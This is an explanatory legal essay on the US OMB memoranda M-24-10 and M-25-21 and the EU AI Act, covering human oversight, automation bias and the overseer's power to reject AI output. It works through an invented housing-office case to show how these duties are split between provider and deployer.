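# Legal duties on the appropriate use of AI, the power not to use a system, and how a deployer can show that staff use AI as intended

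## The laws, the parties and the problem they address

Public offices, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise the people who make decisions. A program ranks job applicants, marks a suspicious patch on a scan or recommends refusing a benefit, and a member of staff then decides what to do. Governments have begun to regulate this arrangement. American rules require federal agencies to use AI appropriately. European rules add that the person overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it or to reject its output. Both sets of rules depend on staff noticing when the advice is wrong and then rejecting it.

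### The American order and the European Act

The American rule began as a presidential instruction to the federal administration. Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, set out eight principles for the development and use of AI. One, on the government's own use, promised training so that federal staff would understand the benefits, risks and limits of AI in their jobs. The order also called for guidance to agencies on the "effective and appropriate use of AI". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued that guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In April, Vought (2025), OMB's new director, replaced the guidance with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum still requires agencies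 to set "clear expectations for their workforce on appropriate AI use", particularly where AI supports consequential decisions. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to adopt its minimum safeguards for the most consequential uses. The memorandum governs only the agencies' own conduct and gives members of the public no rights.

The European rule is in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the power not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Nobody has to comply with that article yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems,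 which the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. For systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the delay was needed because technical standards and official guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The law firm Cooley says that under the old timetable, organisations would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks to measure it against. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes for the amendments, 57 against and 174 abstentions. A milder duty concerning staff has applied since February 2025. At first, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Since July 2026 they need only take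 measures to support that literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

### A housing office and its AI system

Suppose a software company has sold a public housing office an AI system that reads each application for assistance and the applicant's income records, then recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker sees the recommendation next to the file and makes the decision. One applicant is a warehouse worker who lost her job in March. The system relies on last year's income and recommends refusal. Her dismissal letter is on the fourth page of the attachments in her file.

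The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines the *provider* as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In our invented example, that is the software company. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the housing office. Private, non-professional use does not make someone a deployer. If the housing office had commissioned the system and run it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, whether or not anyone paid for the system.

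The caseworker is the *overseer*, the natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. The Act has no single word for this role. Its Article 26, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, refers to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a caseworker's competence is of little use if she can see that a recommendation is wrong but needs a manager's signature to depart from it.

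The *intended purpose* is the use for which the provider designed the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider states it in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and its sales material, so a promise in a brochure can form part of it. The *instructions for use* are the information that the provider gives the deployer, in particular on the system's intended purpose and proper use. Suppose the company built its system for first applications from private households. A housing office that later runs requests for emergency shelter through it is using it outside its intended purpose, even if the system performs well. The Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when it results from predictable human behaviour. The 2026 amendments did not change any of these definitions.

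### Where the office stands under each regime

Both regimes apply their main duties only to some AI systems. In Europe, these are *high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the general public, describes them as uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The American category, since April 2025, is *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. M-25-21 formed this category by merging the two in M-24-10, which the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, describes as "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

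The housing office falls within the European category. Point 5(a) of the Act's Annex III, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such benefits. The annex does not mention housing, but *Recital 58*, on the same site, counts "social and housing assistance" among these benefits. It says special care is needed because applicants typically depend on the benefits and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority.

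A high-risk system remains high-risk when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system as high-risk even if it only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. It also classifies as high-risk a system that ranks applicants for social housing by income, household size and urgency, because such a system can "substitute or influence human decision-making".

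The examples also show where the high-risk category ends. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual's claim for care benefits is high-risk. A chatbot that only supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt from the high-risk duties because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program that translates applications is also exempt. For the factual chatbot, the Commission's reasoning relies on the case handler reviewing its output, so that the decision does not rest on that output alone. The exemption therefore assumes a check whose reliability is in doubt. A court could disagree with the Commission, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

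The American memorandum, M-25-21, covers the example just as clearly if two conditions are met. Section 6 lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and item (m) covers decisions on requests for critical federal services and benefits, "to include loans and access to public housing". The memorandum applies only to AI that federal agencies use, or that others use on their behalf, and local housing authorities run most public housing in the United States. The office in the example would therefore have to be part of a federal agency. The recommendation must also be a principal basis for the decision.

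That second condition depends on the part that the output plays, or that the agency expects it to play, in the decision, whereas the European category depends on what the provider intends the system to do. If caseworkers at a federal housing office read every file first and glanced at the recommendation afterwards, the agency could argue that the output was not a principal basis for their decisions and that the safeguards did not apply. To argue this honestly, the agency would need to know how its caseworkers actually use the system. A European office whose staff worked the same way would still have a high-risk system.

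The date on which the European duties would apply to the housing office depends on the age of its system. A transitional rule applies if the provider first put that type and model on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, that rule ends on 2 August 2030. Cooley gives the 2030 date for public-authority systems without limiting it to older ones, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, does the same. However, the sentence that sets the 2030 date comes at the end of a paragraph about systems already on the market, and the recital announcing the December 2027 date makes no exception for public bodies. On the more natural reading, a housing office that buys a newly launched system in 2028 has to comply from the start, while one with a 2026 model has until 2030.

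### Two sides of appropriate use

The definitions section of M-25-21 does not define "appropriate use". The duties in both regimes suggest that the phrase covers two things.

One side of appropriate use is scope, which means that the organisation uses the system only for what it was made for. The Act requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Vought names as a source of risk the "inappropriately repurposed" system, which is used in a context nobody intended. An inspector can check scope by comparing the office's logs with the instructions. The instructions describe first applications from private households, so requests for emergency shelter in the logs would show that the office had used the system outside its scope.

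The other is how much weight the caseworker should give each recommendation, since even within its proper scope the system will be right about some applicants and wrong about others. For the warehouse worker's application, that depends on the dismissal letter and on whether the caseworker has read it, and no document settles it in advance.

An office can keep to a system's intended use without properly reviewing its output, or review the output carefully while using the system for something else. Caseworkers may use the system only for first applications, as the instructions require, but approve every recommendation without reading it. Others may carefully consider its advice on emergency shelter, although the provider did not design it to give any. If the instructions tell the deployer to have a person review each recommendation, approving recommendations unread also breaches the instructions.

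Three terms describe errors in how much weight people give a machine's output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept that output automatically or rely on it too much. A driver shows this bias when she follows her navigation system's directions without checking the road signs, even though the turn is usually correct and no harm results. *Over-reliance* is following AI advice when the person would have done better without it. For example, a man types a colleague's surname correctly but accepts the spelling checker's change to a more common name. *Under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice when following it would have been better. A bank's software might warn a customer that a payment looks like fraud, but she dismisses the warning because the last two were false alarms, and she loses the money.

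Automation bias is a disposition, whereas the other two terms describe what happens in particular cases. As long as the system is right, a housing office caseworker with a strong automation bias makes no visible mistake, and her decisions look the same as those of a colleague who studied every file. Over-reliance can also have other causes. For example, a caseworker with forty files to close by Friday may follow a recommendation she distrusts.

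The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the person can tell which it is. This qualification means the caseworker is not blamed for what she could not have known. If the dismissal letter had never reached the office, refusing the warehouse worker would still have been the wrong outcome, but the caseworker would have relied on the system reasonably.

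The freedom to reject advice is not enough to secure this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the system is right about 92 applications in every 100 and wrong about 8. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation makes 8 wrong decisions. A second caseworker, anxious to show independence, reverses 8 recommendations at random. On average she corrects less than one error and adds more than seven, ending with about 15 wrong decisions. A third reads the files and reverses the 8 wrong recommendations, so she makes no wrong decisions. Yet her override rate, the share of outputs that a person rejects or changes, is 8 per cent, the same as the second caseworker's.

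## How the US order became duties on federal agencies

Section 10.1(b) of Executive Order 14110 directed OMB's director to issue guidance that would "strengthen the effective and appropriate use of AI" (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements*). The order defined more than thirty terms, but not "appropriate use". It listed minimum practices for government uses that affect people's rights or safety. Friedler and Selbst (2025) reproduce the list in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*: public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice that AI is in use, continuous monitoring, and human reconsideration of adverse decisions. The list did not include training for the staff who operate a system, which OMB added.

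These instructions bound only federal agencies. A private hospital had no duty under them, even if it used the same software as a federal one. A city housing authority that depended on federal grants had none either, because OMB did not require agencies to make the practices a condition of financial assistance. Biden's order defined "agency" to exclude the independent regulatory agencies, but OMB's memoranda cover them because OMB also acted under two statutes that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. Those statutes still required guidance after Trump revoked the order.

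### What M-24-10 asked of operators

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), on 28 March 2024. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affected rights or safety, "or else stop using" it.

One practice required agencies to give the staff who used a system, whom the memorandum calls operators, enough "training, assessment, and oversight" to interpret its output, act on it, and "combat any human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)". Young defined automation bias as a tendency to favour a machine's suggestions too much and "to ignore or fail to seek out contradictory information made without automation". The dismissal letter on the fourth page of the warehouse worker's attachments is an example of such information.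 Before using a system, agencies also had to complete an impact assessment that covered possible failures "both in isolation and as a result of human users", so they had to consider that a caseworker might approve a bad recommendation.

Agencies had to identify the decisions that the AI was not allowed to make without "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". Where a person could not step in quickly enough, the system needed a fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm.

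People whose rights the AI affected had their own protections. The agency had to tell them when its use of AI led to an adverse decision, such as the denial of a benefit. Where practicable, they could ask for "timely human consideration", and they could "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative". The opt-out did not cover systems used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime, and an agency could waive it for undue hardship.

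### What M-25-21 kept and cut

These practices had been compulsory for four months when Vought replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply.

Young had already used the "principal basis" test to decide whether the safeguards apply, but the presumption around it changed. In 2024, agencies had to report details on uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses, the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis, so an agency that disputes that its AI does so escapes both the presumption and the definition. Disputing this has also become easier. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer, the senior official whom every agency must appoint, could exempt a use on the list. The officer needed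 a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for any high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and a channel for feedback. The table compares them with their predecessors, with separate rows for the fail-safe, notice, and the opt-out.

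| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | In conditions close to real use, with feedback from operators | Before deployment, reflecting expected real-world outcomes | Shortened |
| Impact assessment | Includes failures caused by human users; benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Includes costs, internal review and a signature accepting the risk | Rewritten |
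| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review "where feasible" | Loosened |
| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the system; names automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system; no mention of automation bias | Shortened |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions the AI may not take alone | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Loosened |
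| Fail-safe | Required where immediate human intervention is impracticable | Covers all high-impact uses, but only "when practicable" and consistent with existing practice | Wider but softer |
| Appeal | For AI affecting rights, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" | Wider |
| Public feedback | Consultation of affected communities on AI affecting rights | An option to submit feedback, "where appropriate" | Loosened |
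| Notice of an adverse AI-based decision | Required for AI affecting rights | None | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | None, except in some pilots | Dropped |

The training clause now requires that operators be able "to interpret and act on the AI's output and manage associated risks". An agency could still read "associated risks" to include automation bias, but it no longer has to, and the definition of automation bias has been removed. The oversight clause was weakened more. Agencies previously had to name the decisions their systems could not take alone, which gave inspectors a list to check. They now have to provide only "suitable" oversight, which doesn't require such a list.

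Both memoranda let the chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system, and they set the same test in identical words. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the 2025 standard for waivers as broader and more permissive, which the identical wording does not support. The 2025 memorandum is looser because of a new exemption for pilot programmes, which Langevin also points out. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, if the people affected can opt in or out "when possible", and if the agency applies the practices where practicable. The memorandum gives no figure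 for either limit.

M-25-21 keeps the earlier sanction that if a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The agency's leadership has to apply this rule, and it ends the whole use. The European Act requires that a caseworker be able to set aside a single recommendation, but this rule gives caseworkers no such power. M-24-10 also required agencies not to use a system when tests failed to show its benefits, or when consultation showed that it would do more harm than good. M-25-21 keeps a more general instruction to stop use if "proper risk mitigation is not possible".

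### Continuity and its critics

Friedler, a computer scientist, and Selbst, a law professor, argue that the similarities between the memoranda are more striking than the changes. The memoranda define AI the same way. They also require minimum practices based on a system's purpose, and agencies must stop using a system that does not comply. Chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses remain. Friedler and Selbst attribute this continuity partly to law, because an order from Trump's first term, which no president has rescinded, and the two statutes already required much of this. They also argue that any administration would have had to write something similar, because a government with thousands of different AI uses needs what they call "intermediate instruments", documents specific enough to act on but general enough to fit both a hospital and a wildlife service.

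The text shrank from roughly 14,700 words to 9,700, and they accept that some detail may have been cut merely to save space. They do not attribute the loss of notice and opt-out, or the removal of the words "equity" and "bias", to saving space. They read the loss of notice and opt-out as a turn from individual rights towards the general management of risk. Friedler worked on both the Biden memorandum and the White House white paper behind it, so she has some stake in her thesis that this work endures.

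Langevin objects that the new memorandum, M-25-21, gives agencies so much discretion that protection will depend on their budgets and staff. A large department can build its own review process, while a small one may struggle to set up the basics, even if its systems affect poor or marginalised people. She also cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that earlier federal AI rules required. That finding supports her concern, but it also suggests that implementation was already weak before M-25-21.

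Friedler and Selbst make the stronger argument about the structure of the rules. But the cuts were uneven, removing automation bias, failures caused by human users and the list of decisions a system may not make alone, all of which concerned the person who works with the system. M-25-21 therefore has much less than its predecessor on whether a caseworker relies on advice appropriately, however much of the surrounding structure remains.

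### What agencies had documented by April 2026

OMB published the consolidated inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026, eleven days after the compliance deadline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings starts from a higher 2024 total and puts the growth at 69 per cent. About half of the uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

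Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, or 12.3 per cent of the total. In 2024 they had classed 351, or 16.5 per cent, as affecting rights or safety. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. A gap in the inventory does not prove that the safeguard is missing, and the figure may predate late corrections. The Department of Veterans Affairs told reporters that it had complied, and its updated inventory had entries in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Those 90 are a fifth of all high-impact uses, so if their entries were complete, the share of deployed uses with gaps could not have exceeded 80 per cent.

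The reporters were from a trade news site that asked 28 agencies in April what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide spread of answers:

- The Department of Labor reported full compliance and listed a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal data from documents. It said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
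- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring protocols as unfinished.
- Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the stage before deployment, where the practices do not yet apply.
- The State Department gave no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.
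- Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventory and did not reply.

Homeland Security's missing update matters because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) has files dated 7 April and 4 May, both after the deadline.

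FedScoop found only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it did not class the tool as high-impact. The compliance plans that most agencies published in September and October 2025 had also suggested that waivers would be rare. Langevin notes that the Department of Labor and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected no waivers, though the supervision agency was still working out its procedure for granting them. National Law Review reports that the National Archives would allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

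Agencies had less need of waivers because they could instead decide that a use was not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not, or one for every four that kept the label. Brookings traced individual uses between years and found that 175 of those flagged in 2024, or 85 per cent, were still high-impact in 2025, while agencies had downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies explained more than half of the downgrades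 by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

Some of these judgements are surely right, since a general office assistant is not obviously a danger to anyone's rights. But Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the test "extremely narrow", and Friedler told FedScoop that it could serve as a loophole. She would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to establish. The test also has a circular effect. If a federal housing office avoids the requirements by arguing that its caseworkers form their own view, it no longer has to train or assess them under M-25-21, even though the exemption depends entirely on their independence.

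Outside auditors have examined other parts of the system, such as privacy and procurement, which have little to do with whether a caseworker notices a bad recommendation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, tested OMB's guidance against ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified. The guidance dealt with two and did not fully address the other eight, according to a summary in HSToday's *GAO*. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO told agencies to collect and apply the lessons of earlier purchases.

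### No measure and no outside judge

Both memoranda come closest to addressing that question with the word "assessment" in the clause on operator training. Neither sets a pass mark or a tolerable rate of missed errors, and the agency decides how often to train. One agency might set a quiz at the end of an online course, while another might watch how its caseworkers handle recommendations that it knows to be wrong. Both could report the practice as done. "Suitable" oversight is also open to interpretation, and might mean giving a caseworker an hour for each file or three minutes.

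Friedler and Selbst attribute this vagueness to the limits of OMB's technology office, which cannot supervise thousands of AI uses and has no experts in medicine, policing or housing to judge them. The office therefore needs requirements that it can check easily, and these tend to be procedural "rather than focused on substantive outcomes". This is sensible administration, but appropriate reliance is an outcome, and an agency can follow every procedure without achieving it. There are ways to measure appropriate reliance ("Measuring whether reliance is appropriate"), but neither memorandum requires agencies to use one.

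The agency also assesses its own compliance. Its officials decide whether a use is high-impact, its own staff carry out the "independent" review, and another of its officials signs to accept the risk. The chief AI officer, who oversees compliance and grants waivers, is also supposed to "champion their agency's AI goals". OMB can ask to see the documents, and agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and exemptions. The weakness predates 2025, since M-24-10 also put promotion and control in the same office and its independent reviewers were also insiders.

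The first round of reports, in 2024, shows how much depends on the agency. Friedler and Selbst compare two departments under the same rules. Veterans Affairs obtained extensions for almost all of its 145 uses affecting rights or safety, but it wrote serious evaluations of the rest. The first concern it named about a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide was that clinicians "might over-rely on statistical risk estimate". It therefore showed clinicians the risk factors behind each estimate and left the choice of treatment to their clinical skill. The Department of Justice had 140 such uses and took no extensions. It gave the key risks as "None" for every use it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system with well-known problems of inaccuracy and false alerts. Friedler told FedScoop that the 2025 inventory no longer has the same level of detail from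 Veterans Affairs.

So a federal housing office could test its system, sign the impact assessment, train its caseworkers every year and have a caseworker decide each application. It could still refuse the warehouse worker because nobody opened page four. She could appeal, but M-25-21 would not require the office to tell her that an AI system had recommended the refusal.

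## How the EU AI Act divides the duty between provider and deployer

Under the AI Act, a European housing office would have to tell the warehouse worker that it was using an AI system on her application. M-25-21 does not require this of an American office. The American memoranda apply only to agencies that use AI, whereas the Act also binds the company that supplies the software. The company must build a system that people can oversee, and the housing office must put capable people in charge of it.

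### What the company must do before the sale

The European Commission's *Article 9*, from the official online edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the company, as provider, to run a risk management system, which is a documented process repeated throughout the AI system's life. The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when offices use the system as intended. It must estimate how serious the risks are, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as running requests for emergency shelter through a system built for first applications. Reports from offices already using the system may reveal further risks. The company must then adopt measures against the risks it has found.

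The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the provider must act against the risks of misuse. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use, while misuse appears in point (b). Article 9(5), however, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes both points. The wider reading makes more sense, because under the narrower one a provider would have to evaluate the risks of misuse but could then ignore them.

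The company must reduce risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The housing system relies on last year's income, so its assessments will be wrong for people who have recently lost a job. The company could make the system search the attachments for dismissal letters, have it flag every file with unopened attachments, or at least warn offices about the problem. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this, so the company makes the first judgement.

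The company must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The tests have to show that the system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including the one on human oversight. The company should therefore arguably test whether people can oversee the system as well as how often its recommendations are right, although Article 9 does not explicitly require this.

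Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, it lists the minimum contents of the logs, including who verified a match. It has no such list for a system like the housing office's, and does not expressly require a record of whether the caseworker opened the file or changed the recommendation.

The provider then writes the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", which is close to the American phrase "appropriate use". The instructions have to state, among other things:

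- the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs
- the human oversight measures
- where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

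In good instructions, the provider would tell the housing office that the system is right about 92 applications in 100, and that it is less accurate when an applicant's income has changed since the last tax year. With only the overall accuracy figure, a caseworker would have no reason to check the warehouse worker's file more carefully than any other.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the other requirements. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build some of them in, such as a screen that shows the recommendation only after the caseworker has opened every attachment. It can leave others to the deployer, such as having a second caseworker read every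 refusal, but it must still identify them before the sale.

### What the caseworker must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Two of them, setting the output aside and stopping the system, are covered in the section "The overseer's power not to use the system". The other three concern the overseer's understanding, without which she would have little basis for rejecting anything.

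Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so that the caseworker can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. She would need to know that the system reads income records but not letters. She should also be able to notice if it suddenly started refusing everyone who worked for one large employer, perhaps because the employer had changed its payslip format.

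Point (b) requires that she can "remain aware" of automation bias, in particular when a system provides recommendations for human decisions, as the housing system does. The Act keeps the term, which OMB removed from the American rules. But it requires only awareness, and a caseworker who can define automation bias may still approve files without opening them. The word "remain" suggests that a single initial training session is not enough. It is less clear whether a permanent warning on the screen would be.

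Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly, using the available interpretation tools. Suppose the screen shows "Refuse: 87%". The caseworker might take this to mean the applicant is 87 per cent likely to be ineligible, when the company might mean that offices refused 87 per cent of past applicants with similar records, some of them wrongly.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully used cameras to look for banned fans, two trained stewards would each have to check a match,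 without relying on the other's word, before anyone turned the visitor away.

This rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself just because using two checkers is inconvenient, but legislators can remove the second check even though a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation.

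### What the housing office must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The office must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It could, for example, block requests for emergency shelter from entering the system. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time for each file, but the article sets no minimum. Article 26(3) leaves the office free to organise its own resources when it carries out the company's oversight measures. For example, the company can require a second reader for refusals, but the office chooses that reader and sets her workload.

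If the office controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Under this duty, the office may be partly at fault for the warehouse worker's refusal if staff entered last year's income when they had evidence that it had changed. If the system fetches tax records from a national database automatically, the office may have no control over them, in which case the problem lies in the company's design.

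The office monitors the system according to the instructions and, where relevant, reports what it finds to the provider. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition of a serious incident, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. A series of wrongful refusals could therefore qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. For some risks, the office must also suspend use, a duty related to the power not to use a system.

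The office must keep logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant challenges a refusal after eight months, the office may therefore have lawfully deleted the log, provided no other rule required it to keep one. When the system runs on the company's servers, the office might not control the logs.

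Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers who "will be subject to the use" of it. That wording fits employees whom a system ranks or monitors better than caseworkers who consult one about an applicant. Caseworkers would have a much stronger claim to be informed if the office used the system's logs to rate them. Applicants have a clearer right, because the office must inform them when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. They can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and obtain an explanation of individual decisions, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an overview for education technology companies.

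### The impact assessment and the literacy duty

A public housing office must also assess the system's possible effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Private organisations that provide public services have the same duty, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* lists housing among those services. The duty also covers deployers of certain systems in banking and insurance, but not most private employers.

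The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain. The office describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It also explains how it will carry out human oversight according to the instructions, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when it considers that something has changed. An office can complete the assessment without any evidence that its caseworkers catch mistakes, because the article requires only a description of the oversight.

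The 2026 amendments reduced this paperwork. Previously, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection impact assessment. Now, if the data protection assessment already meets some of the requirements, the office may refer to it or include the relevant parts. This avoids duplication, but an assessment of how the office handles personal data may cover very little about how caseworkers handle recommendations.

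*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article on the duties of public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states may exceed, while the provider's obligations are fully harmonised. On this reading, a member state could require its housing offices to test, before a system goes live, whether caseworkers notice wrong recommendations, but it could not add its own design requirements for the provider.

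The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the amendments softened, is much broader. It covers providers and deployers of every kind of AI system, including the office's exempt translation program. Their literacy measures must take account of people's experience and training, the context of use and the people affected. The European Union says in the recitals of its amending regulation that it softened the duty because a stringent one did not suit every type of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller businesses in particular.

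This change will matter less than it seems for overseers of high-risk systems once Article 26(2) applies, because that article still requires them to have the "necessary" competence and training. An office cannot satisfy it by pointing out that Article 4 guarantees no particular level of literacy. Until December 2027, however, only the softer duty in Article 4 applies.

### When the office becomes a provider

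Under the text in RGPD's *Article 25*, a deployer counts as the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The same applies if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.25*.

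An office could do this without realising. Suppose it uses a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters, and a manager writes a prompt that makes the chatbot rank housing applicants. The office has turned a writing tool into a high-risk system, and must now do the risk management, testing and documentation it would otherwise expect from a supplier.

Emergency shelter requests are a less clear case. The housing system is already high-risk, so the rule about turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one does not apply. To become the provider, the office would have to make a "substantial modification", which Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Retraining the system on shelter requests would probably count. If caseworkers enter the requests into unchanged software, the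 office breaches the instructions, but it has arguably not modified the system, and so remains a deployer. The system would then be advising on shelter even though no one had done a provider's assessment for that use.

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this expressly includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. A company is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. If a chatbot supplier's terms include such a clause, the housing office could take on a provider's obligations without the documents it needs to meet them.

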